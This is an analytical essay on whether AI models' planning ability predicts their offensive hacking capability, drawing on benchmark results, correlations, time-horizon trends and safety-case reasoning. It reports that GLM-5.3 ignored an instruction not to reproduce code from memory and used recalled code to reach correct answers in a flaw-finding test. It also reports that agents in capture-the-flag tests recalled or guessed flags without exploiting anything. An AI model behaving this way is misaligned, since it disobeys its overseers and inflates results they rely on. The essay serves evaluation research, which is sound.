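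Differences in scaffold, the agent software that runs a model, complicate these comparisons. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular dates closed models' progress on such operations from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Yet Irregular called GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed no scenarios, "materially similar" to GPT-5.2. Irregular had run GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding agent, with web search and up to 1,000 tool calls, and GPT-5.2 in an agent that Irregular built. It may also have retested GPT-5.2 later under better conditions. If the choice of agent decides whether a model finishes a scenario, the gap between the model's scores on single skills and whole operations partly reflects the agent.

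### Whether planning belongs in a list of hacking skills

Irregular leaves planning out of its classification of attack skills because planning isn't specific to security, though the company says weak planning commonly holds AI systems back. Using coding as its example, Irregular says it excludes general skills partly because the boundary is hard to draw. It adds that security tests already exercise these skills indirectly, since a model given many network records will probably write a program to read them, and that other evaluators give such skills enough attention.

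These are good reasons to keep a catalogue of security skills short. They matter less for prediction, because a predictor only has to vary with the outcome and needn't be specific to it. Indirect testing is even a disadvantage for prediction, because when a scenario tests planning only in combination with other skills, an evaluator can't tell whether planning caused a failure.

The boundary is also less strict than it appears. Irregular lists writing malicious software as a separate skill, although it overlaps heavily with ordinary coding, because in the company's experience it is distinct enough to test separately. The same standard could apply to planning. If models that do equally well on general planning puzzles differ in how well they plan attacks, attack planning should have its own entry. If they don't, a general planning test could replace part of the security testing at lower cost.

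Irregular's classification does not list planning by name, but some of its entries cover parts of it. One is the ability to rank known weaknesses by their chance of success and the risk of discovery, which is close to attack choice in PentestEval. Others include deciding what to look for first inside a network and judging which leads are probably dead ends. Irregular also says that it monitors planning during its evaluations. In its account of CyScenarioBench, it says that operational ability differs from technical skill because it requires orchestration, the coordination of many techniques and decisions towards one objective.

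### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Exploit benchmarks are between Atomic Tasks and whole operations in difficulty, but they usually test a model on a single program. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* describes CyberGym as a test in which a model reads code, looks for security flaws and checks that each one is genuine. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

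Finding one flaw takes little planning in the sense used here and depends much more on knowledge and careful reading. The model has to decide which parts of the code to examine and when to give up, and poor choices can waste a lot of effort. But reading one file doesn't change what is true in another. In classical planning terms, the actions have almost no preconditions or effects, so their order affects how long the search takes but not whether it can succeed.

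Exploiting flaws depends more on the order of steps than finding them does. An attack on a well-protected program may have to combine several flaws, each giving the attacker something the next one requires. This resembles the network of three machines on a smaller scale. But the attacker may also have to invent the steps, which no planning puzzle tests. A planning score should therefore predict flaw-finding poorly, exploitation somewhat better, and whole operations best.

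Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, show how one model's standing changes across such tests. The table compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model. Nobody had independently verified the figures when Z.ai announced them.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3's result as a share of Mythos 5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% | 101% |
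| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% | 70% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 | 58% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 | 53% |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well behind at exploiting them. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai acknowledges the model is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations. Because the same model can be strong at one part of hacking and weaker at another, a planning score that predicts one part may not predict the other.

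The timed results suggest that planning may matter. With four extra hours, GLM-5.3 completed 24% more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 36% more. Mythos 5 may have gained more because it was better at changing its approach after failed attempts. But the tasks left after two hours were presumably the harder ones, so greater technical skill would produce the same pattern.

### GLM-5.3 on exploits and on operations

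Two outside evaluations suggest that GLM-5.3 is nearly equal to the leading models at writing exploits but far behind them at completing whole operations. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports both. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment.

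The exploit figures come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, is strongly capable of building complete exploits by itself. On ExploitBench, where the task was to attack Google's Chrome browser in an isolated environment, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Mythos in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so it doesn't show that either model is better at the task. On an internal Anthropic benchmark, the success rates were 4% for GLM-5.3 and 6% for Mythos.

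Chance is unlikely to explain the gap on the scenarios, where GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 and Astra completed 9 of 10. If the models were equally able and the two sets equally hard, a gap this large would arise about three times in a thousand. The sets were not identical, but they would have to differ considerably in difficulty to explain the result. Even if GLM-5.3 had faced Astra's ten scenarios plus three impossible ones, it would have completed only three of those ten.

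The two comparisons involve different competing models, which is the main difficulty. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish news report, adds Irregular's results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. A dash in the table marks a result that these accounts don't give.

| Model | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
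| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 3 of 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | At least one |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 12 of 12 |

The missing result for Mythos Preview matters most. If it completed nearly every scenario, it would be far better than GLM-5.3 at whole operations despite equal exploit skill, and something else, possibly planning, would have to explain the difference. If it completed about a quarter, GLM-5.3's two results would be consistent, and Astra might simply be better at both exploits and whole operations. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's older ranges, which makes a high score more likely, but those ranges contain different attacks.

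The two tests also count success differently. Irregular counts a scenario as solved if the model completes it at least once, while Anthropic's percentages are shares of all runs. Z.ai's page, *GLM-5.3*, describes ExploitBench as having 41 tasks, so Anthropic's 410 runs were probably ten per task. GLM-5.3's 50 successes could then come from five tasks that it solved every time, or include at least one success on all 41. Its score under Irregular's method could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 100%.

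Different scoring rules probably also explain why Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and Anthropic reported 12%. Z.ai used a coverage score, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Z.ai also compared the model with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview. As a result, GLM-5.3 looks closer to the best Anthropic models in Anthropic's results than in Z.ai's.

Kimi K3's results show that the two tests require different technical skills. In August 2026 it became the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's scenarios, but it never completed an exploit in Anthropic's test. At least one scenario therefore doesn't require the ability to attack a modern browser. Because of this difference, models could rank differently on the two tests even if they all planned equally well.

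The figures for GLM-5.3, Mythos and Astra mostly reflect differences between the tests. They are compatible with a separate planning ability but don't demonstrate one. To test for one, evaluators would have to run all three models on the same scenarios and exploit tasks, with the same scaffold and number of attempts.

A comparison between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is more suggestive. Z.ai says it built both on the same base model but trained GLM-5.3 in longer and more varied task environments. GLM-5.2 completed no scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed three. Help Net Security reports that in those three, GLM-5.3 moved from a foothold in one application to internal services, built alternative connections through the network and coordinated work on several machines. This work requires steps in sequence, and practice on longer tasks may have taught the model to order them. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks,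 so refusals don't explain its ten failures.

GLM-5.3 also improved on long tasks outside security. KrASIA reports that it ranked second on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software engineering projects, up from fifth for GLM-5.2. This fits Irregular's view that the ability to manage long tasks is not specific to hacking. But Z.ai's extra training also improved coding and security skills, and GLM-5.3 wrote and repaired many of its own tools during the scenarios. Atomic Task scores for both versions would show how much of the improvement came from single skills.

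### Correct answers without exploitation

A study of planning as a predictor also needs an accurate measure of exploitation, which success on a hacking test doesn't always provide. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Irregular found that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed without analysing all the code.

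In some runs the remembered code only supported a finding that the model had already reached, so the 80% isn't the share of successes that depended on memory. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem isn't limited to GLM-5.3. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, because the model learned the code during training.

Telling a model not to output code from memory may not stop it from doing so. Irregular explicitly gave GLM-5.3 this instruction, but the model repeatedly output code from memory anyway and used it to reach correct answers. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed this.

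The same weakness affects capture-the-flag challenges. *CTF-ABACUS* (2026) examined 1,435 attempts and found that only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came from verified exploitation. An agent might instead recall a flag that was published, guess the flag, or find it somewhere the designers didn't intend.

Errors of this size could reverse a ranking. Suppose one model recovers 60 flags out of 100 and another recovers 50. If 62% of the first model's flags came from real exploitation and 87% of the second's did, the true totals are about 37 and 44. A planning test that correctly ranked the second model higher would look like a bad predictor if judged by the raw counts.

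Even errors that affect all models alike make a predictor look worse than it is. If the errors are random, the correlation that researchers observe is

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂),

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the planning test and the hacking test, meaning the share of the variation in each score that reflects real differences between models. With a true correlation of 0.70 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, researchers would observe only about 0.51. The verified share of flags isn't itself a reliability, so the figures from *CTF-ABACUS* can't go straight into the formula.

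Recall could also push the correlation in the other direction, because it isn't a random error. If the models that remember more published hacking solutions also remember more solutions to planning puzzles, the two scores will be correlated for a reason unrelated to planning. Renaming the puzzles and using private hacking tasks would reduce this problem. For public challenges, evaluators would have to check how the agent obtained each flag before counting it.

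## Correlations between benchmarks, and trends in task length

Random errors in a hacking test lower its correlation with any predictor. General capability raises the correlation, because it lifts scores on most benchmarks together. A correlation between planning and hacking scores is therefore informative only if it is higher than the correlation between benchmarks with no special connection.

No published study appears to have correlated general planning scores with exploitation scores across many models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* comes closest. It plots models' general capability against their scores on an autonomous attack benchmark and finds no simple linear relationship, since several of the most capable models did not get the highest attack scores. According to the paper, the most dangerous models are those better at multi-stage planning and evading defences,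 even if their knowledge or coding scores are not the best.

If so, planning adds predictive value. But the paper seems to judge planning from the attacks themselves, and a model that completes an attack will look like a good planner. Willingness may also explain part of the pattern, because the closed models all outscored the open ones and seemed more inclined to complete the attacks.

### How closely benchmarks agree

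Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (Epoch's notes on its method count 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, but its main text and common sense both support the order given here.)

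A block puzzle and a hacking test are different kinds of benchmark, so a correlation of about 0.68 between their scores would be unremarkable. The correlation would suggest a special connection between planning and hacking only if it were stronger than hacking's correlation with mathematics or general reasoning across the same models.

The 0.68 is a rough baseline, because some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.98. A single pair is therefore very weak evidence, though the median over many pairs is more stable.

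The choice of models also affects the correlation. Epoch points out that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. One set of results in its database runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while another covers only models released since December 2024. Correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span a longer period. A researcher could therefore get a high correlation between planning and hacking just by including very old models.

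### Why a correlation can disappear among similar models

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, found almost the opposite of Epoch's result. They compared 12 models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their scores as agents that fix software, use a command line or handle customer requests. Most correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on the knowledge test MMLU differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems.

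Restricted range explains part of the disagreement with Epoch. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on the general tests, so they differed little on the predictor, and chance and other skills accounted for most of the differences in the outcome. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is even, the correlation in the narrower group is

*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *r* is the correlation among all models and *u* is the spread of the predictor in the narrower group divided by its spread among all models. A correlation of 0.75 falls to 0.49 when the spread halves and to 0.27 when it shrinks to a quarter.

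The data in *APTBench* also show this happening with a planning score. Qin and colleagues built their own test for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. In one task, the model chooses the correct plan for installing a piece of research software, while the wrong plans have steps missing, added or out of order. In another installation task, it writes the next command. The scores therefore allow a comparison of planning with one part of execution.

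| Models compared | Number of models | Rank correlation between choosing the plan and writing the command (author's own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 0.81 |
| The nine largest | 9 | 0.63 |
| The five best planners | 5 | −0.50 |

Across the full set of models, better planning correlates strongly with better command writing. An evaluator who looked only at the five leading models might conclude that better planners write worse commands, because the correlation among them is −0.50, but five models are far too few to rely on that figure.

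A narrow range pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't make it negative, so the negative results need another explanation. They could be due to chance, since there are at most 12 models and some lack scores. They could also be due to training, because the general scores come from base models and the agent scores from finished versions, and some developers may have trained much harder for agent work in between. The selection of models could also matter, because if models are included for being strong at either general knowledge or agent work, those weak at both are missing and the rest will seem to show a trade-off.

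Qin and colleagues also found that scores on their own questions, many of which they made from records of successful agent runs, correlated strongly with scores on SWE-bench Verified. A cheaper written test can therefore predict how well an agent will work, at least when the questions come from the same kind of work. However, those scores combine planning with writing commands and finding bugs, so the planning questions may not be responsible for the correlation. A hacking test built this way would also look more like a graded attack plan than a block puzzle.

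### Separating planning from general capability

Partial correlation is the standard way to test the added-value claim. It measures how closely two scores are related once a third has explained as much of each as it can. With *x* for planning, *y* for exploitation and *z* for general capability, the formula is

*r*(*xy*·*z*) = (*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) *r*(*yz*)) / √((1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²)).

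Suppose planning and exploitation scores correlate at 0.75, and each correlates with general capability at 0.85. General capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 between them, which is 0.0275 below the assumed 0.75. Dividing this difference by 0.2775, the share of variance in each score that general capability leaves unexplained (1 − 0.7225), gives a partial correlation of 0.10. In a linear forecast, general capability would explain 72.3% of the variation in exploitation, and adding the planning score would raise this to 72.5%.

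The partial correlation is very sensitive to the raw correlation between planning and exploitation. If the raw correlation were 0.80 instead of 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.28, and if it were 0.70, the partial correlation would be −0.08. Ten models are too few to tell these cases apart. The 95% interval for a raw correlation of 0.75 would run from about 0.23 to 0.94, and the interval for the partial correlation from about −0.60 to 0.72.

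A study would need about 85 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, or about 30 to detect one of 0.5. It would be hard to find 85 models that are independent of one another and able to exploit at least some security weaknesses.

The measure of general capability can also distort the answer. Epoch combines benchmark results into a single index, and the median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, partly because the index includes the benchmarks. If the index included the planning test or the hacking test, controlling for the index would remove some of the link that researchers want to measure, so they should leave both tests out.

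An imprecise measure of general capability has the opposite effect. Suppose planning and exploitation each correlate at 0.9 with true general capability and have no other connection. Their partial correlation should then be zero. But if the available measure of general capability has a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.46, because the planning score reflects some of the general capability that the measure does not capture. A positive partial correlation is therefore weak evidence for planning unless the measure of general capability is reliable.

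### Blocksworld and hacking scores from 2024

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 challenges from professional capture-the-flag competitions. The fastest human team took 2 minutes to solve the easiest challenge and almost 25 hours to solve the hardest. Without help, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Cybench also has a guided mode, in which the model answers a series of questions that lead to the flag, such as which file contains the weakness. Cybench therefore has three scores: flags captured without guidance, flags captured with guidance, and the share of guiding questions answered correctly, including the last one, which asks for the flag.

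Valmeekam and colleagues tested seven of the eight models on the 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems from PlanBench. They gave most models the problems both with and without a solved example in the prompt.

| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Flags without guidance, of 40 | Flags with guidance, of 40 | Guiding questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97.8% | – | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
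| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 47.3% | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 48.1% | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 57.6% | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.2% | 12.6% | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.8% | 16.8% | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |

The rank correlations between the two benchmarks are all positive, but they range from weak to nearly perfect.

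| Cybench score (author's own arithmetic) | Blocksworld, no example (7 models) | Blocksworld, one example (6 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags without guidance | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Flags with guidance | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Guiding questions answered | 0.71 | 0.94 |

With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide, running from about −0.60 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.27 and from about −0.08 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.78. Only the correlation of 0.94 would pass a conventional significance test, and it is the highest of six results. The unguided ranking also rests on very few successes, because each model captured only two to seven flags. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page ranks the same models by partial credit and places o1-preview second instead of tied for third. That ranking correlates with Blocksworld at 0.54 when the prompt has no example.

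For the six models tested both ways, adding the solved example raises the correlation with unguided flags from 0.29 to 0.78, a surprisingly large difference. It also moves Llama 3.1 405B from first to third among these models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third to first. There is no theoretical reason to expect one prompt to predict hacking better than the other, so an evaluator who tried both and reported only the better result would greatly overstate the evidence.

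Cybench's guided mode roughly approximates the experiment proposed earlier, in which every model gets the same external planner, because its questions break each challenge into steps. If Blocksworld scores measure planning that hacking requires, guidance should weaken the correlation and help the weakest planners most. The correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.49 with one version of the Blocksworld test but rose from 0.27 to 0.36 with the other. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the better planners, gained three flags, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the weakest, lost one. Differences of one to three flags could easily be chance, so these results neither support nor refute the idea.

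The model that fits worst is o1-preview, which was by far the best planner but captured no more flags without guidance than Claude 3 Opus. A prediction based on planning scores would have greatly overestimated its hacking results at the time. It answered the largest share of guiding questions, which suggests that it understood many of the individual steps but did not finish the attacks. Refusals don't explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues recorded only five, all by Claude 3 Opus.

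### Forecasting hacking scores without a planning test

A planning score should also be compared with simpler forecasts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting benchmark scores, none of which uses a planning test. Some predict a model's score directly from its release date or training computation. Others first estimate the model's general capability, then use that to predict the score.

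They measured general capability in two ways. The first, PC-1, is a statistical summary of a model's results on many benchmarks. When they used it to predict scores on a benchmark, they left that benchmark out of the summary, which avoids the circularity described above. The second is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points using PC-1, 8.0 using Elo, 10.2 using training computation and 14.6 using release date. A planning score would have to improve on these errors, though they might be larger in predicting hacking scores, because the benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning rather than agent work.

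The Cybench forecasts combine a linear rise in Elo over time with an S-shaped rise in benchmark score as Elo increases. The first forecast fitted the S-shaped curve to results from the researchers' own simple scaffold, and the second added the best published results. The predicted scores for January 2026 were 55% with the simple scaffold and 66% with better ones. The second forecast predicted a score of 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

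The forecasts were too low. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 82% of its attempts on a subset of Cybench, according to the system card quoted by Peters, a software engineer who studies hacking tests. Interpolation puts the second forecast at 82% in about July 2026, so the result came seven or eight months early (author's arithmetic). The comparison is inexact because the subset may be easier than the full benchmark.

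Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because the forecasts did not account for models that reason at length before answering. Such models were already far ahead on planning puzzles in late 2024. A forecast that used planning scores might therefore have been less cautious, but it could also have overestimated o1-preview. Nobody appears to have made such a forecast at the time.

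Pimpale and colleagues report SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and Elo scores for 13 models. These scores can also be used to calculate a partial correlation, though for software engineering instead of planning.

| Comparison across 13 models (author's own arithmetic) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Elo and Cybench | 0.86 |
| SWE-bench Verified and Cybench | 0.89 |
| Elo and SWE-bench Verified | 0.73 |
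| SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, controlling for Elo | 0.76 |

Skill at fixing software seems to predict hacking skill even after controlling for general capability. The rough 95% interval for the partial correlation is 0.32 to 0.93. This is a useful precedent because it suggests that a skill not specific to security can add predictive value.

The partial correlation may overstate the relationship, however. The two tests used the same scaffold, so a model that handled its tools badly would have done badly on both. Elo measures which answers people like, so it is an imprecise measure of general capability, and controlling for an imprecise measure inflates partial correlations. Without the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the partial correlation also falls to 0.58 and its interval includes zero.

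The same calculation can be done for planning with the seven models that also have Blocksworld scores, including OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o1-mini. The partial correlation between Blocksworld and Cybench, controlling for Elo, is 0.51 across all seven without a solved example and 0.91 across the six that also have scores with one (author's own arithmetic). The samples are too small and too narrow for these positive correlations to be reliable support for the added-value claim. The seven models' Elo ratings span only 59 points, and the better planners tend to have lower ratings, the reverse of what a general capability measure should show. Three of the seven also solved the same number of Cybench challenges. A larger study could repeat the calculation to test the claim more reliably.

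### Task length as a measure of progress

Time horizons are another way to compare general ability with hacking ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering tasks. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run a model on all of them, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

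Peters applied this method to hacking and gives the curve as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *β* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. Human time stands in for difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of success where *θ* equals *β*, and the length of the tasks at that point is its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks.

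| Series | Type of task | Success rate | Horizon reported | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, as Peters reports it | Software | 50% | About 60 minutes in 2025 | About 7 months |
| METR, as AISI calculates it | Software | 80% | – | 4.2 months since late 2024 |
| Peters | Hacking | 50% | 6 minutes in mid-2025 | About 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 50% | About 3 hours in early 2026 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
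| AISI | Hacking | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

Peters tested nine models on about 550 tasks from five collections. The tasks range from typing a single command to capture-the-flag challenges that take a day. He describes the work as a rough research note. Each model had one attempt per task, and he used an AI model to help estimate how long most of the tasks take humans. Some models searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access.

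A study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At the recent doubling time Lyptus measured, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

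AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit.

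Time horizons from different studies are hard to combine. Peters found a horizon of 6 minutes in mid-2025, and Lyptus found one of about 3 hours in early 2026. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, that thirtyfold increase would take more than two years, so most of the gap must come from differences in tasks, human completion times and testing conditions.

The starting point causes similar trouble. Working backwards from 6 minutes at one doubling every 5 months gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, while Lyptus puts it at 30 seconds. Nobody would use GPT-2 for hacking, but this disagreement explains much of why one study reports a doubling time of 5 months since 2019 and the other reports 9.8 months.

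### Two rising trends and what they can predict

A general time horizon is closer to a measure of general capability in agent work than to a planning score. Longer tasks usually have more steps to plan, but a long task may instead involve a lot of reading or a single difficult calculation, and a model can fail it through bad execution as easily as through bad planning.

Still, the software and hacking trends are similar. AISI estimates that, since late 2024, the length of tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months on METR's software tasks and every 4.7 months on its own cyber tasks. If both lengths keep growing steadily, a model's result on software tasks will predict its result on hacking tasks over time, but so would its release date or any other steadily growing quantity.

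Predicting which of two current models is the better hacker is a different problem. Imagine three generations of models, with two models in each:

| Generation | Model | Planning score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | C | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | D | 55 | 40 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 75 |
| 3 | F | 85 | 70 |

Across all six models, the ordinary correlation between planning and hacking is 0.98, but within every generation, the model that scores higher on planning scores lower on hacking. An evaluator who used planning scores to predict whether E or F is better at hacking would therefore be wrong, and could not tell this from the correlation.

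The published trends can't show such a pattern, because researchers usually fit them only to the best models of each period. This excludes most comparisons between models released at about the same time, which are needed to test a predictor of this kind. AISI also notes that its selection of models differs slightly from METR's, so the points on the two curves don't match exactly.

Peters's results suggest that general horizons might also give useful early warning of hacking ability. In mid-2025 the hacking horizon was about a tenth of the software horizon. At one doubling every 5 months, it would take about 17 months to reach the level that the software horizon had already reached. But Peters thinks much of the gap may come from how he estimated human times. For the hardest tasks he used the speed of elite competition teams, who work much faster than the professionals METR timed. If so, the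 real delay is shorter than 17 months.

Researchers could test whether general ability or planning predicts hacking by scoring the same models on the predictor and on hacking, subtracting the trend over time from each score, and correlating what remains. The partial correlation formula does this if *z* is the release date. If planning predicts hacking, a model that plans unusually well for its release date should also hack unusually well for that date. Adding general capability as a second control would test the claim that planning adds predictive value beyond general capability.

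The remainder after this subtraction is small and noisy, however. In Peters's results, the lightweight o4-mini slightly outscored the larger o3, released on the same day. Peters attributes this difference mainly to chance, since each model attempted each task only once, and even a perfect planning test would fail to predict such differences. He suggests five attempts per model and more tasks that take an hour or longer.

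## Using a planning score to decide whether a model is safe to release

A developer can conclude from a low planning score that a particular new model is harmless only if poor planning rules out dangerous hacking ability. A correlation across many models shows only that the two scores tend to rise together, which is a much weaker claim.

The most detailed proposal for inferring safety from low scores uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to cyberattacks. It uses an inability argument, meaning that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. The evidence comes from hacking exercises, and a planning test could replace those only if it met the same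 conditions.

### From a risk to a test

The argument begins with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an AI model helps a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure at the level of someone with one to three years of security experience. Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated skills, because an AI model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

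A planning score is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because planning matters most in long attacks and the easiest attacks tend to be short. A model that plans too badly to get through a company network might still help an analyst exploit one exposed machine. The analyst can also do the planning, deciding where to use an exploit that the model writes. A planning test is therefore relevant mainly to models that attack alone over many steps.

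The developer then chooses proxy tasks, concrete tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. A proxy task is adequate if failing it implies that the risk model is not a concern. A task could meet this standard because it resembles the steps of the attack, or because it strongly predicts success at the essential steps for some other reason. A sliding-tile puzzle doesn't resemble hacking, so it would have to qualify as a predictor, and the correlations available so far are much too uncertain for that.

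A proxy can seem sensible and still be wrong. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of tests that measure how convincing a model's phishing emails are. One researcher has argued that scammers write suspicious emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, those tests measure the wrong skill.

A low planning score doesn't show that a model is harmless, even if the attack requires planning, because software such as Incalmo can supply part of the plan. In the network of three machines, an agent that never works out that B comes before C can reach C only by luck, but the model doesn't have to be the part of the agent that works this out. A developer would have to run a hacking test to show that the model stays harmless with help from such software.

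The next step is to set a pass mark. Goemans and colleagues would ideally do this by giving the tasks to people at each skill level, with only internet search to help them. This wouldn't work for block or tile puzzles. A year or two in security is unlikely to make anyone better at them, so the analyst and the more experienced attacker would probably get similar scores. Evaluators would instead have to set the mark using models whose hacking ability they already knew.

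Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks that the model does badly on. This is easy to do with planning tests, because the same model can look like a strong or a weak planner depending on the puzzle. To prevent this, an outside body would need to choose the puzzles in advance.

The template treats every claim as either true or false, but suggests that developers could assign probabilities instead. If four independent claims each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be about 66%. Adding a fifth independent claim, that a low planning score rules out dangerous hacking, with a 60% chance of being true, would lower the chance that all five are true to about 39%.

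### Testing the steps that cost attackers most

Google DeepMind's framework selects tests based on the time and money each stage of an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is AI making resource-intensive stages quick and cheap. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the working days and money needed to repeat 13 major attacks, including the Equifax breach, without AI. They call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the total resources.

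| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing malicious tools | 36% | 9 |
| Studying the target | 19% | 7 |
| Pursuing the objective | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the tools | 8% | 4 |
| Setting up remote control | 6% | 3 |
| Installing software to keep access | 3% | 2 |

Planning isn't in the table because attackers plan during every stage. The experts estimated the time for each stage as a whole, so the survey can't show whether planning is a bottleneck. The experts could find out by splitting each stage's working days into time spent deciding what to do and time spent doing it. If deciding took 10% of the total, AI that made every decision instantly would directly save an attacker 10%, while AI that prepared the tools instantly would save 36%. However, good planning could also reduce the time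 spent carrying out decisions, since a bad early decision can waste days of work.

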